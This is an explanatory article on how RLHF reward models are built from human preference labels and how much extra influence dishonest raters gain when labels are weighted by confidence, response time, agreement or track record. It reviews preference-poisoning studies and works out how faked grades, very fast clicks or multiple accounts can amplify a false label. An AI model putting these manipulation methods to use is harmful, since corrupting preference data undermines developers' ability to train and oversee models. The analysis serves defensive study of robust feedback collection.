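# How far dishonest raters can shift a reward model when feedback is weighted by confidence, timing or track record

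## How do human ratings become a reward model, and who might corrupt them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mainly for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. The people who choose are raters (also called annotators or labellers), and each recorded choice is a label.

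The simplest form of the method counts every label equally. Some methods give more weight to labels that look confident, fast or widely shared, or that come from a rater with a good record, so that the model learns more from good judgements and less from bad ones. But a dishonest rater who can obtain this extra weight has more influence on the model than one label would normally give them. How much more depends on the weighting formula and on what the rater can falsify.

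### From one comparison to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for training a language model with human feedback. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for any answer to any prompt. Finally, the language model being trained answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not judge these new answers, so an error in the reward model can pass into the language model.

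To produce a label, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The rater may be a contractor for a data vendor or a chatbot user asked to pick between two replies. In many interfaces, raters grade the answers on a scale, for instance five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, most developers then discard the grade and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

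The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects these choices to scores. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

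Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the log loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1 (own calculation, with invented scores). The gap of 1 means the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the label shifts the scores, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore shifts them 2.7 times as strongly as one that confirms them, whether the contradicting label is a lie or an honest correction.

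Now suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and 75 choose A. The loss is smallest when σ(gap) equals 0.75, which means a gap of about 1.10. Large projects rarely have that many opinions on one pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that such projects typically show each comparison only once, and that a single choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. The reward model has to infer the size of the gap from similar comparisons. If the only label on a pair is false, there is no honest label of the same pair to offset it.

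Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. It keeps the same log loss, but an answer's score becomes a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen earlier copy.

### A weight for every label

Lambert notes that DPO treats every pair of answers equally, and the ordinary reward-model loss does the same. The weighted version multiplies each label's loss by a number of its own:

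total loss = Σ wᵢ × [−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))], summed over all labels i.

Here wᵢ is the metadata weight of label i, a multiplier based on information about who gave the label or how they gave it. If every wᵢ is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss. A label with a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as two identical labels with a weight of 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the best-fitting scores, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

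The weights come from four kinds of information:

- stated strength, the rater's own report of how much better, or how surely better, the preferred answer is;
- response time, on the view that people decide faster when their preference is strong;
- agreement with the other raters who judged the same pair;
- a reliability score, which estimates from a rater's past labels how often that rater is right.

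One public dataset, MultiPref, supplies all four. It contains annotations from 227 crowdworkers, four per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues used its response times, agreement between raters and the raters' own grades of their preferences ("clear" or "slight"). Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used its rater identities to estimate reliability. Response time also has a theoretical basis. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) starts from the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. This model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the time taken is ignored.

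Published methods differ in how closely they follow the weighted formula. Huang and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by a weight, but only after merging several raters' votes into one label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put a weight w on the label as given and 1 − w on the opposite label, so a label with w below one half counts on balance as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. For Llama 2, Meta used graded preferences to set a margin, which it subtracted from the score gap inside the loss so that a strong preference required a wider gap. The Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. Kaufmann and colleagues sort comparisons from strong to weak and train on the order. The weighted loss is at best an approximation of the Llama 2 and Kaufmann methods, though in both the rater still supplies information that determines how far a label can move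 the scores.

It is hard to tell how common any of this is inside the leading companies. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance of human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown.

### Careless, strategic and malicious raters

Much of the error in preference data involves no dishonesty. Cao and colleagues list inattention, misunderstanding, low effort and accidental clicks, and they cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency is presumably honest disagreement about taste. Carelessness can also bias the data in one direction, as when tired raters keep picking the longer answer.

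Purely random errors do much less harm than coordinated ones. In the pair on which 75 of 100 raters prefer A, replacing 20 of the raters (15 who prefer A and 5 who prefer B) with people who click at random changes the expected vote to 70 to 30 and shrinks the fitted gap from 1.10 to 0.85. If the 20 replacements all choose B, the vote is 60 to 40 and the gap drops to 0.41 (own calculation). More random clicking would move the gap toward zero but never past it, whereas enough deliberate votes for B would reverse the order of the two answers.

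A strategic rater misreports a real preference to pull the result toward it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would produce an average of 5. Reporting 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 the rater believes in. The rater wants a model that is good by their own values and has no wish to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines the ideal, a strategyproof training method. Whatever the other raters submit, no rater can expect such a method to produce a better model by their own values if they label according to false preferences instead of true ones.

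Malicious raters submit false labels or false metadata to corrupt the model, and their target may be narrow. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who wants a language model to write longer answers, which cost more where companies charge by length. The attacker also wants the model to stay as harmless as before so that nobody notices. To explain why hired professionals might misreport, they cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport. The theorem is a good reason to expect strategic raters, but it explains little about sabotage, because a saboteur's motive comes from outside the vote.

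The three kinds of rater can look identical on a single label, where all we see is that the worse answer won. They differ over many labels, and a method that copes with one kind may fail against another. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) therefore separates adversarial attacks from random noise caused by annotation errors and limited expertise. Weighting schemes were mostly developed to handle noise. Huang and colleagues mention that some raters may be adversarial, but their main experiments use disagreement already present in two datasets and add no attackers.

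### What an attacker may control

The most limited attacker is a rater who can only choose between two answers to a prompt, all written by someone else, and who picks the worse one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic case, and contrasts it with a strong adversary who can replace comparisons or inject new ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sets the same limit, with an attacker who works inside a fixed dataset and cannot generate new pairs. Wang and colleagues also argue for this limit, objecting that earlier attacks planted secret trigger words in the prompts, although raters can typically only adjust the rankings.

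Their own attack, though, also assumes access that a rater would usually lack. It searches the entire dataset for the labels most worth flipping, and uses a reward model trained on clean data to leave out flips that would do conspicuous harm. A contractor sees only the comparisons they are given to rate, so the attack fits an insider with access to the whole dataset better than a single crowdworker.

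Some raters also write the prompts, so they could put a trigger phrase into them. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, the rater chats with the model and then picks between two replies.

Weighting lets a dishonest rater falsify the metadata as well as the label, and the four sources of weight differ a good deal in how easily one person can fake them. A rater can fake stated strength with a single click, by choosing "clear" instead of "slight". Response time is nearly as easy to fake, since the rater decides when to answer. Agreement is harder to fake alone because honest raters will vote against a false label on a pair with an obvious winner, so the attacker has to look for close calls or bring accomplices. A reliability score depends on a whole history of labels, which the attacker must first build up.

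If raters may take on as many tasks as they like, a dishonest rater can also gain influence by completing more of them than anyone else, which requires no false metadata.

An attacker with several accounts can submit more ratings and also fake agreement between raters. Four accounts that judge the same pair can produce a unanimous vote. In voting theory, a rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part more than once under different accounts. Conitzer and colleagues remark that this property matters for votes over the internet but is irrelevant when a faculty meeting votes by raising hands. Preference data comes from both kinds of setting. A vendor that knows its workers personally leaves less room for duplicate accounts than a thumbs-up button open to every user of a chatbot. However, companies do not always train on these clicks and may use them only to compare models.

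*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, reports that developers crowdsource preference data at scale. But it treats the attacker's access to that workforce as a premise, "not a verifiable fact", so it does not establish that attackers are among the raters.

### Shares of raters, labels and weight

A claim that 5% of the feedback is dishonest may refer to people, labels or weight, and these shares can differ widely. Suppose 2 of 100 raters are dishonest (own calculation, with invented numbers). The 98 honest raters give 50 labels each, 4,900 in all, and the two dishonest ones give 350 each, 700 in all. The dishonest raters are then 2% of the people but supply 12.5% of the labels. If their labels carry twice the average weight of the honest ones, they hold 22% of the total weight. If the weighting works as intended and gives their labels half the average honest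 weight, they hold under 7%.

The contamination share (ε) is the share of labels that come from dishonest raters, and the effective share is those raters' share of the total weight. The effective share matters most for a weighted loss, because each label counts in proportion to its weight.

Experiments usually report the share of labels corrupted rather than the share of raters. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the training pairs, which could represent the work of one very busy rater or hundreds of occasional ones. Converting that share into a number of raters requires knowing who labelled what, and public datasets often leave that out. Huang and colleagues used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so they grouped its annotations by position in the list as a stand-in for six raters. MultiPref does identify its raters, and a tail of them had very low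 reliability scores. Huang and colleagues found that most of these raters had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so they add to the head count but contribute few of the labels.

The number of labels depends on how they are counted. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a single ranking by one person could add 36 comparisons to the data. Lambert explains that the InstructGPT team averaged the pairs from each prompt because prompts with more answers would otherwise have contributed more to the total loss. This averaging changed how much one person's judgement counted, even though it wasn't based on trust in the rater.

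Merging votes also makes each rater's share of the weight harder to define. When Huang and colleagues combine several raters' votes into one label, a lone dissenter may have no label attributed to them. The dissent still lowers the weight of the majority's label, so a dishonest rater can weaken honest judgements without holding any weight.

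## Why weight ratings by confidence, timing or track record?

The ordinary loss gives the same weight to a label from a rater who could hardly choose and one from a rater who saw an obvious winner. Weighting methods are meant to give the clearer judgment more influence.

Knowing how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another helps to rank answers that nobody compared directly. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, a rater who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B probably also prefers B to C. An honest rater's stronger preferences also tend to be more accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the lower-scoring answer 38% of the time when the score gap is 0.5, but only 5% of the time when it is 3 (own calculation). A method that gives strong preferences extra weight should therefore learn from cleaner data. Both benefits depend on raters signalling strength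 honestly.

### Stated strength

The most direct way to learn how strongly raters prefer an answer is to ask them. Meta did this for Llama 2, where the grade sets the margin m:

margin loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m).

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved m outside the logarithm:

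scaled loss = −m × log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is the weighted loss with the rater's stated strength of preference as the metadata weight, so a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

The margin loss uses the grade to set how wide the gap should be, while the scaled loss uses it to set how much the label counts. If all 100 raters give the top grade on the pair where 75 of them prefer A, the best-fitting gap under the scaled loss stays at 1.10, because equal weights cancel out. Under the margin loss, it grows to about 3.7 (own calculation).

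Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare the losses for a range of predicted gaps. For a "much better" label (m = 3) they are:

| Score gap the model predicts | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right answer, wide gap) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (right answer, narrow gap) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong answer, narrow gap) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 (wrong answer, wide gap) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

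They object that the margin loss penalises a model heavily even when it ranks the answers correctly, as in the second row, and that this could drive the model away from correct predictions. That cannot happen for the pair itself, because the loss pushes the gap wider in the right direction. Any damage would have to come through other pairs that share the same model parameters. The scaled loss is largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round by a wide gap.

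To test the losses, the NVIDIA team collected new grades for the answers in HelpSteer2. Three to five raters judged most pairs, and they could not declare a tie. The team kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of the tasks because even those three grades were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. So m in this experiment is an average of three raters' grades rather than one person's claim, and it already reflects some agreement between raters.

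The reward models all started from the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained on 6,766 pairs. The team evaluated them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. Models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training began from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order.

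A gain of about one point is modest evidence, because the team tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best. The advantage almost vanished when the team used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error margins of about 3 points.

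Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also argue that the scaled loss should be less sensitive to annotation errors. They reason that raters make more mistakes when one answer is only slightly better, because it is fairly clear when an answer is much better. The scaled loss gives more weight to "much better" labels, so the errors should matter less. They don't report error counts by grade, but their argument fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more wrong choices on close pairs.

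In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%). This gives some direct support for weighting by confidence, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance (own calculation, p about 0.17). The retest also measured whether choices were stable, not whether they were correct. The researchers found the slight preferences unreliable enough to leave them out of the data for their model, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

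Stated preference strength tracks other judgements of quality. In the NVIDIA data, it correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points on a five-point scale. However, raters scored each answer for helpfulness immediately before comparing the two, so much of this agreement may come from raters staying consistent with the scores they had just given.

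Later comparisons have not produced a clear winner. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on both HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the margin loss won in four. The researchers also proposed a method without fixed multipliers, which divides the range of possible score gaps into one interval per grade and learns the interval boundaries from the data. Its best version had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons.

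Their main results leave out the ordinary loss, so they give little evidence on whether grades are worth using at all. But in a separate test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and HelpSteer2, the ordinary loss led to 433 errors on RewardBench and the learned intervals to 282. The exact grade seems to matter less than its rough size, because moving every label by one grade hardly changed performance.

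Grades also depend on who collects them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, using the same scale. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding tasks, whose grades cluster around "better", while Translated managed the multilingual raters, whose grades cluster around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. If vendor habits are the cause, a scaled loss would give one vendor's labels more weight for reasons unrelated to quality.

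### Response time

Response time costs nothing to collect and asks nothing extra of the rater. The case for using it rests on the drift-diffusion model.

Suppose a rater is comparing answers A and B. The balance of evidence starts at zero, rises when the rater notices something in favour of A and falls when something favours B. On average it changes at a constant rate v, called the drift, which equals A's true value minus B's, but random noise also pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A if the balance reaches a boundary at +a first, and B if it reaches the one at −a first. The time this takes is the decision time. A cautious rater sets the boundaries further from zero, and so decides more slowly but makes fewer mistakes.

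Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v, or a² when v is zero.

The function tanh is close to av for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. A strong preference therefore produces a fast decision, because a large drift carries the balance almost straight to a boundary. With a weak preference the balance wanders for longer. For a boundary of 1, and in arbitrary units of time, the formulas give (own calculation):

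| True difference in value | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better answer) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

The last two rows show how timing could help. Raters would choose the worse answer about once in 400 labels when the difference is 3, and about once in 22,000 when it is 5, so telling these cases apart from choices alone would take more than a thousand labels. The average time raters take differs by 40% between the two cases, so timing should distinguish them with far fewer labels.

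Sawarni and colleagues proved a general version of this for reward functions that are weighted sums of features. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are added. Their method first roughly estimates the rewards and the expected response time for each pair, then refits the rewards with a loss designed so that small errors in those estimates largely cancel out.

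The proof and the experiments both assume that all raters share one reward function and that their decisions follow the drift-diffusion model. The most realistic experiment took prompts and images from a public dataset of about 500,000 examples, used an existing scoring model in place of the true rewards, and simulated both choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. The new method had clearly lower error than learning from choices alone. This confirms that the method works when people behave as the theory describes, but the experiment used no human response times.

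In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues aimed to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree, when nobody knows who gave which label. An estimate based on choices alone can be wrong, because choices show how many people favor each option but not how strongly each person favors it.

Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer A, with a difference of 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer B, with a difference of 4 (own calculation, with a boundary of 1). The average preference favours B by 0.4, but about 58% of the votes go to A, and a model fitted to the votes would put A ahead by 0.17. Collecting more votes would not correct this error. Response times would help because they reflect how strong each preference is. The minority takes 0.25 units of time on average, and the majority takes 0.92.

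Their estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight calculated from the response time, and averages the results. The weight grows without limit as the response time approaches zero, which is dangerous if raters can fake their speed. The height of the boundary also comes from the recorded times. Echenique and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true average even if every rater contributes only one label. They assume that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious.

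In the paper's simulations, the error of the choice-only method stopped falling as data was added, while the error of the method that used response times kept shrinking. The paper also tests both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one, such as 10 dollars, later. With 5,000 of these choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the group's average preference, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The choice-only estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both are very close to the target, so ignoring response times did little harm on this data. The task was also much simpler than judging two pages of text.

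Response times might also help a reward model adapt to new people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a model that predicts an unfamiliar rater's next choice from a few earlier ones. They proved that with choices alone the model can remain wrong about some raters however many examples it is given, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The negative result is for a simplified single-layer transformer, so it may not hold for the much larger networks used as reward models.

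Reading time is a serious complication for language models because recorded times include it, and long answers take longer to read however obvious the winner is. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known, but note that with language it may depend on the text. People also differ in their usual pace, so four seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another.

### Comparing the signals on one dataset

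ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by using only the order of the response times. It compares each response time with others from the same rater, so a naturally quick person does not appear more certain than a slow one.

The method sorts a group of one rater's labels from fastest to slowest. The model should then give the fastest label the widest score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the next fastest a narrower one, and so on. An artificial entry with a gap fixed at zero goes at the bottom of the list. Every real label has to rank above it, which forces the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one.

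Training maximises the probability of the whole ranking. The probability that an entry ranks first is its e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over all entries in the list, and the same rule then applies to the entries that remain. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 1.7 for a rater's fast label and 0.5 for a slow one, and the list ends with an entry whose gap is fixed at 0. The ranking with the fast label on top has a probability of 0.42, against 0.17 if the two labels swap places (own calculation). A list with one label and the zero-gap entry gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so labels without a response time can be used in the same training run.

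In simulations where raters had different speeds, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the ordinary loss. The team then tested each signal in a separate run on MultiPref. They ranked response time and stated strength within each rater's own labels. They ranked agreement without separating the raters, because it describes the comparison rather than any one rater.

They repeated each run 30 times with different divisions of the data and evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, a newer test with different prompts:

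- Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss, and matched its final result with about 30% fewer comparisons.
- Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Response time performed poorly, even though the team also grouped labels by text length to allow for reading time.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the MultiPref procedure may have made response times unreliable. Raters also had to grade their preference, judge several separate qualities and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded time. They also point out that MultiPref has only two grades of stated preference strength, so many labels tied and could not be ranked against each other. A simpler task or a finer scale might give better results.

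In one control, the team ranked labels in random order, and the model still did better on held-out MultiPref data than one trained with the ordinary loss, apparently because the ranking step reduced overfitting. The random order brought no such benefit on RewardBench 2. An improvement on data from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a signal measures strength.

The NVIDIA experiments also support favouring ratings that agree. Their best reward model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7 when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put back the tasks on which raters disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the grades for a task instead of the three closest.

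Measuring agreement costs more than collecting the other signals because several people have to judge the same pair. Weighting by agreement can also hide real differences in values. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, giving the pair a low weight treats a lasting difference of opinion as if it were careless rating.

### Consistency and track record

A developer can also assess the rater's reliability instead of judging each label separately. A simple way to do this, without computing a full reliability score, is to check whether the rater gives similar answers to similar questions.

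Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied this check to PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score single items from 0 to 100. They counted one person's scores for two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% were. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The median PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on more than a third of their own similar pairs, so the problem was not confined to a few careless people. Personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation between raters.

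Inconsistent raters differed from the others in their judgements too. PluriHarms asks people how harmful a request to an AI system would be. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the requests.

Filtering by consistency therefore removes noise but also changes what a model learns to treat as harmful. The stricter verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly everything above 90 can't give two of those items scores 15 points apart, so a harsh rater can look consistent without reading carefully. This may partly explain why consistent raters tend to be stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve one.

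### Which signals do developers use?

Stated strength of preference has the clearest record of use in released models. Meta used it for Llama 2 but dropped the margin for Llama 3. NVIDIA used the scaled loss to train a public reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which it then used to train a chat model. In October 2024, that reward model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench. NVIDIA stopped using the benchmark in its later work on HelpSteer3, partly because the best models were scoring close to the maximum and partly because quirks in the benchmark's answers could favour some models.

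Agreement among raters serves mainly as a filter, giving each label a weight of either one or zero. Both HelpSteer teams set aside the grades furthest from the rest, then removed tasks on which the remaining raters still disagreed widely. They also excluded pairs with an average grade of zero from reward model training.

Track records can determine whose ratings are used to train a reward model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues credit strict recruitment and the removal of under-performing raters for some of the high agreement in HelpSteer3. Such checks give each rater either full weight or none. Continuous reliability scores, which would adjust a rater's weight with each new label, appear mostly in research papers.

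Of the three signals, response time is the furthest from practical use. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log it, although recording it would take little extra work. MultiPref is an exception and does log response times.

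## How much extra influence can a weight give a dishonest rater?

Suppose a dataset has n labels and a share ε of them comes from dishonest raters. Set the average honest weight to 1 and call the average dishonest weight A, the weight ratio. The dishonest labels then hold εnA of the total weight and the honest ones hold (1 − ε)n. The number n cancels, which leaves

effective share = εA / (εA + 1 − ε).

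The table gives the effective share for several values (own calculation):

| Dishonest labels (ε) | A = 1 | A = 1.7 | A = 3 | A = 10 | A = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 33.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 15.9% | 25.0% | 52.6% | 84.7% |

When the dishonest share of labels is small, its share of the weight is roughly that share multiplied by the weight ratio. A ratio of 3 turns 1% of the labels into nearly 3% of the weight, which is probably tolerable for most projects. A ratio of 50 turns the same 1% into about a third of the weight. Just over a sixth is enough to reverse the result on a pair that honest raters split 60 to 40.

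Let A be the average weight on dishonest raters' labels divided by the average weight on honest raters' labels. Because A is a ratio of averages, it is usually smaller than the largest weight divided by the smallest. It falls when honest raters also earn high weights, and when dishonest raters can't get a high weight on every label.

### How high the ratio can go

NVIDIA's scaled loss gives labels a weight of 1, 2 or 3, so A cannot exceed 3. It would reach 3 only if every dishonest rater chose "much better" and every honest rater chose "slightly better", but honest raters also use the stronger grades. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that 33.3% of HelpSteer2 tasks ended in a slight preference and 44.8% in a stronger one, and that the grades had a standard deviation of 1.72. Those figures imply about 28% "better" and 17% "much better", which makes the average weight of the pairs used for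 training about 1.8 (own calculation). A rater who always chose "much better" would then have a weight ratio of about 1.7. This estimate is rough because the published grades are averages over three raters, and individual grades may be spread differently.

How much influence a dishonest rater gains by exaggerating depends on how honest raters grade. In HelpSteer3, the grades from Scale AI's raters cluster around "better". If honest grades average 2, a rater who always exaggerates gets only 1.5 times the weight of an honest one. The ratio is higher when honest raters grade more cautiously.

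Exaggerated grades have less effect under the margin loss that Meta used for Llama 2, because its slope never exceeds 1. If a rater gives a false label to a pair where the model already prefers the right answer by 1 point, the slope is 0.73 with no margin and 0.98 with the top margin of 3. The false grade therefore adds about a third to the label's immediate effect (own calculation), whereas under the scaled loss it would triple that effect.

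Weighting by response time gives a dishonest rater far more influence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) records each choice as +1 or −1 and, for each pair of options, divides the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the true difference in value, so the method is sound for honest raters. But when a pair has only one label, the quotient is ±1 divided by the decision time, so its size has no upper limit as the time gets shorter. If honest decisions take 30 seconds, a false click after 3 seconds has ten times the influence of an honest label, and one after 0.6 seconds has fifty times.

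Collecting repeated judgements of the same pair removes most of a dishonest rater's extra influence. Suppose nine honest raters choose A after 30 seconds each and one dishonest rater chooses B after 0.6 seconds. Dividing the net vote for A by the total time gives 8/270.6, or 0.030, against 0.033 without the false label. If the ten labels instead belong to ten similar pairs, and each vote (+1 for A, −1 for B) is divided by its own time before averaging, the result is −0.14, which favours B (own calculation). Language-model projects are closer to this second case because they typically show each comparison only once.

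A dishonest rater can gain extra influence without answering suspiciously fast, because Li and colleagues subtract a fixed allowance for perceiving the options from the response time and use only the remaining decision time. Suppose the allowance is 20 seconds and honest raters answer after 30, which leaves a decision time of 10 seconds. A dishonest rater who answers after 20.2 seconds has a decision time of 0.2 seconds and fifty times the influence of an honest rater, although the total response time is only about a third shorter (own calculation).

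Sawarni and colleagues use a corrected loss that reacts to timing in a different way. It compares the recorded time T with a predicted time t, and uses a preliminary estimate r₀ of the difference in value. With Y as the choice, +1 or −1, one label pulls the fitted difference towards

(Y − (T − t) × r₀) / t

I derived the following figures from the paper's loss. Suppose r₀ is 1, which makes t about 0.76. A false label pulls towards −0.3 if given instantly, −1.3 if given at the predicted pace, and −10.3 after a pause of ten times the predicted length, so an attacker would do best to wait. Even a truthful label pulls towards −7.7 after such a pause, so an honest rater who took a break mid-task would do nearly as much harm.

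ResponseRank uses only the order of each rater's own response times, so a rater who rushes through everything gains no extra influence. In its MultiPref experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked response times in groups of two. At the start of training, when the model predicts no gap for either label, the faster label in a group has a pull of 0.67 and the slower one 0.17, compared with 0.5 each under the ordinary loss (own calculation). A rater who lies quickly and tells the truth slowly can therefore shift influence from true labels to false ones, but the combined pull of the two labels in a group is no greater than for any other rater.

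### What a high weight costs the attacker

A dishonest rater can easily give a false "much better", but runs some risk of being caught if someone checks the work. NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer2 allow "slightly better" only when the answers are equally correct, and call for "much better" when one is correct and the other isn't. A reviewer can therefore test a false "much better", while a false "slightly better" can pass as a matter of taste. Raters also had to justify each preference in writing. Without a review, an odd grade would hardly stand out, because agreement between the raw HelpSteer2 grades was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

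A dishonest rater who doesn't read the answers saves work and has time to give more labels. If they work ten times as fast as the other raters, they can give ten times as many labels an hour, and under a weight of 1/time each label counts ten times as much. Their influence per hour is therefore a hundred times as large (own calculation).

Agreement among raters is harder for an attacker to fake. Huang and colleagues weight each comparison by how strongly its reliable raters agree, measured by the entropy of their votes. The entropy is zero when all the votes go one way and highest when they split evenly. A setting in the formula determines how sharply the weight drops as votes divide, and so how much extra influence an attacker gains from a unanimous vote. The attacker can produce a unanimous vote without help from honest raters only by controlling every account that judges the pair.

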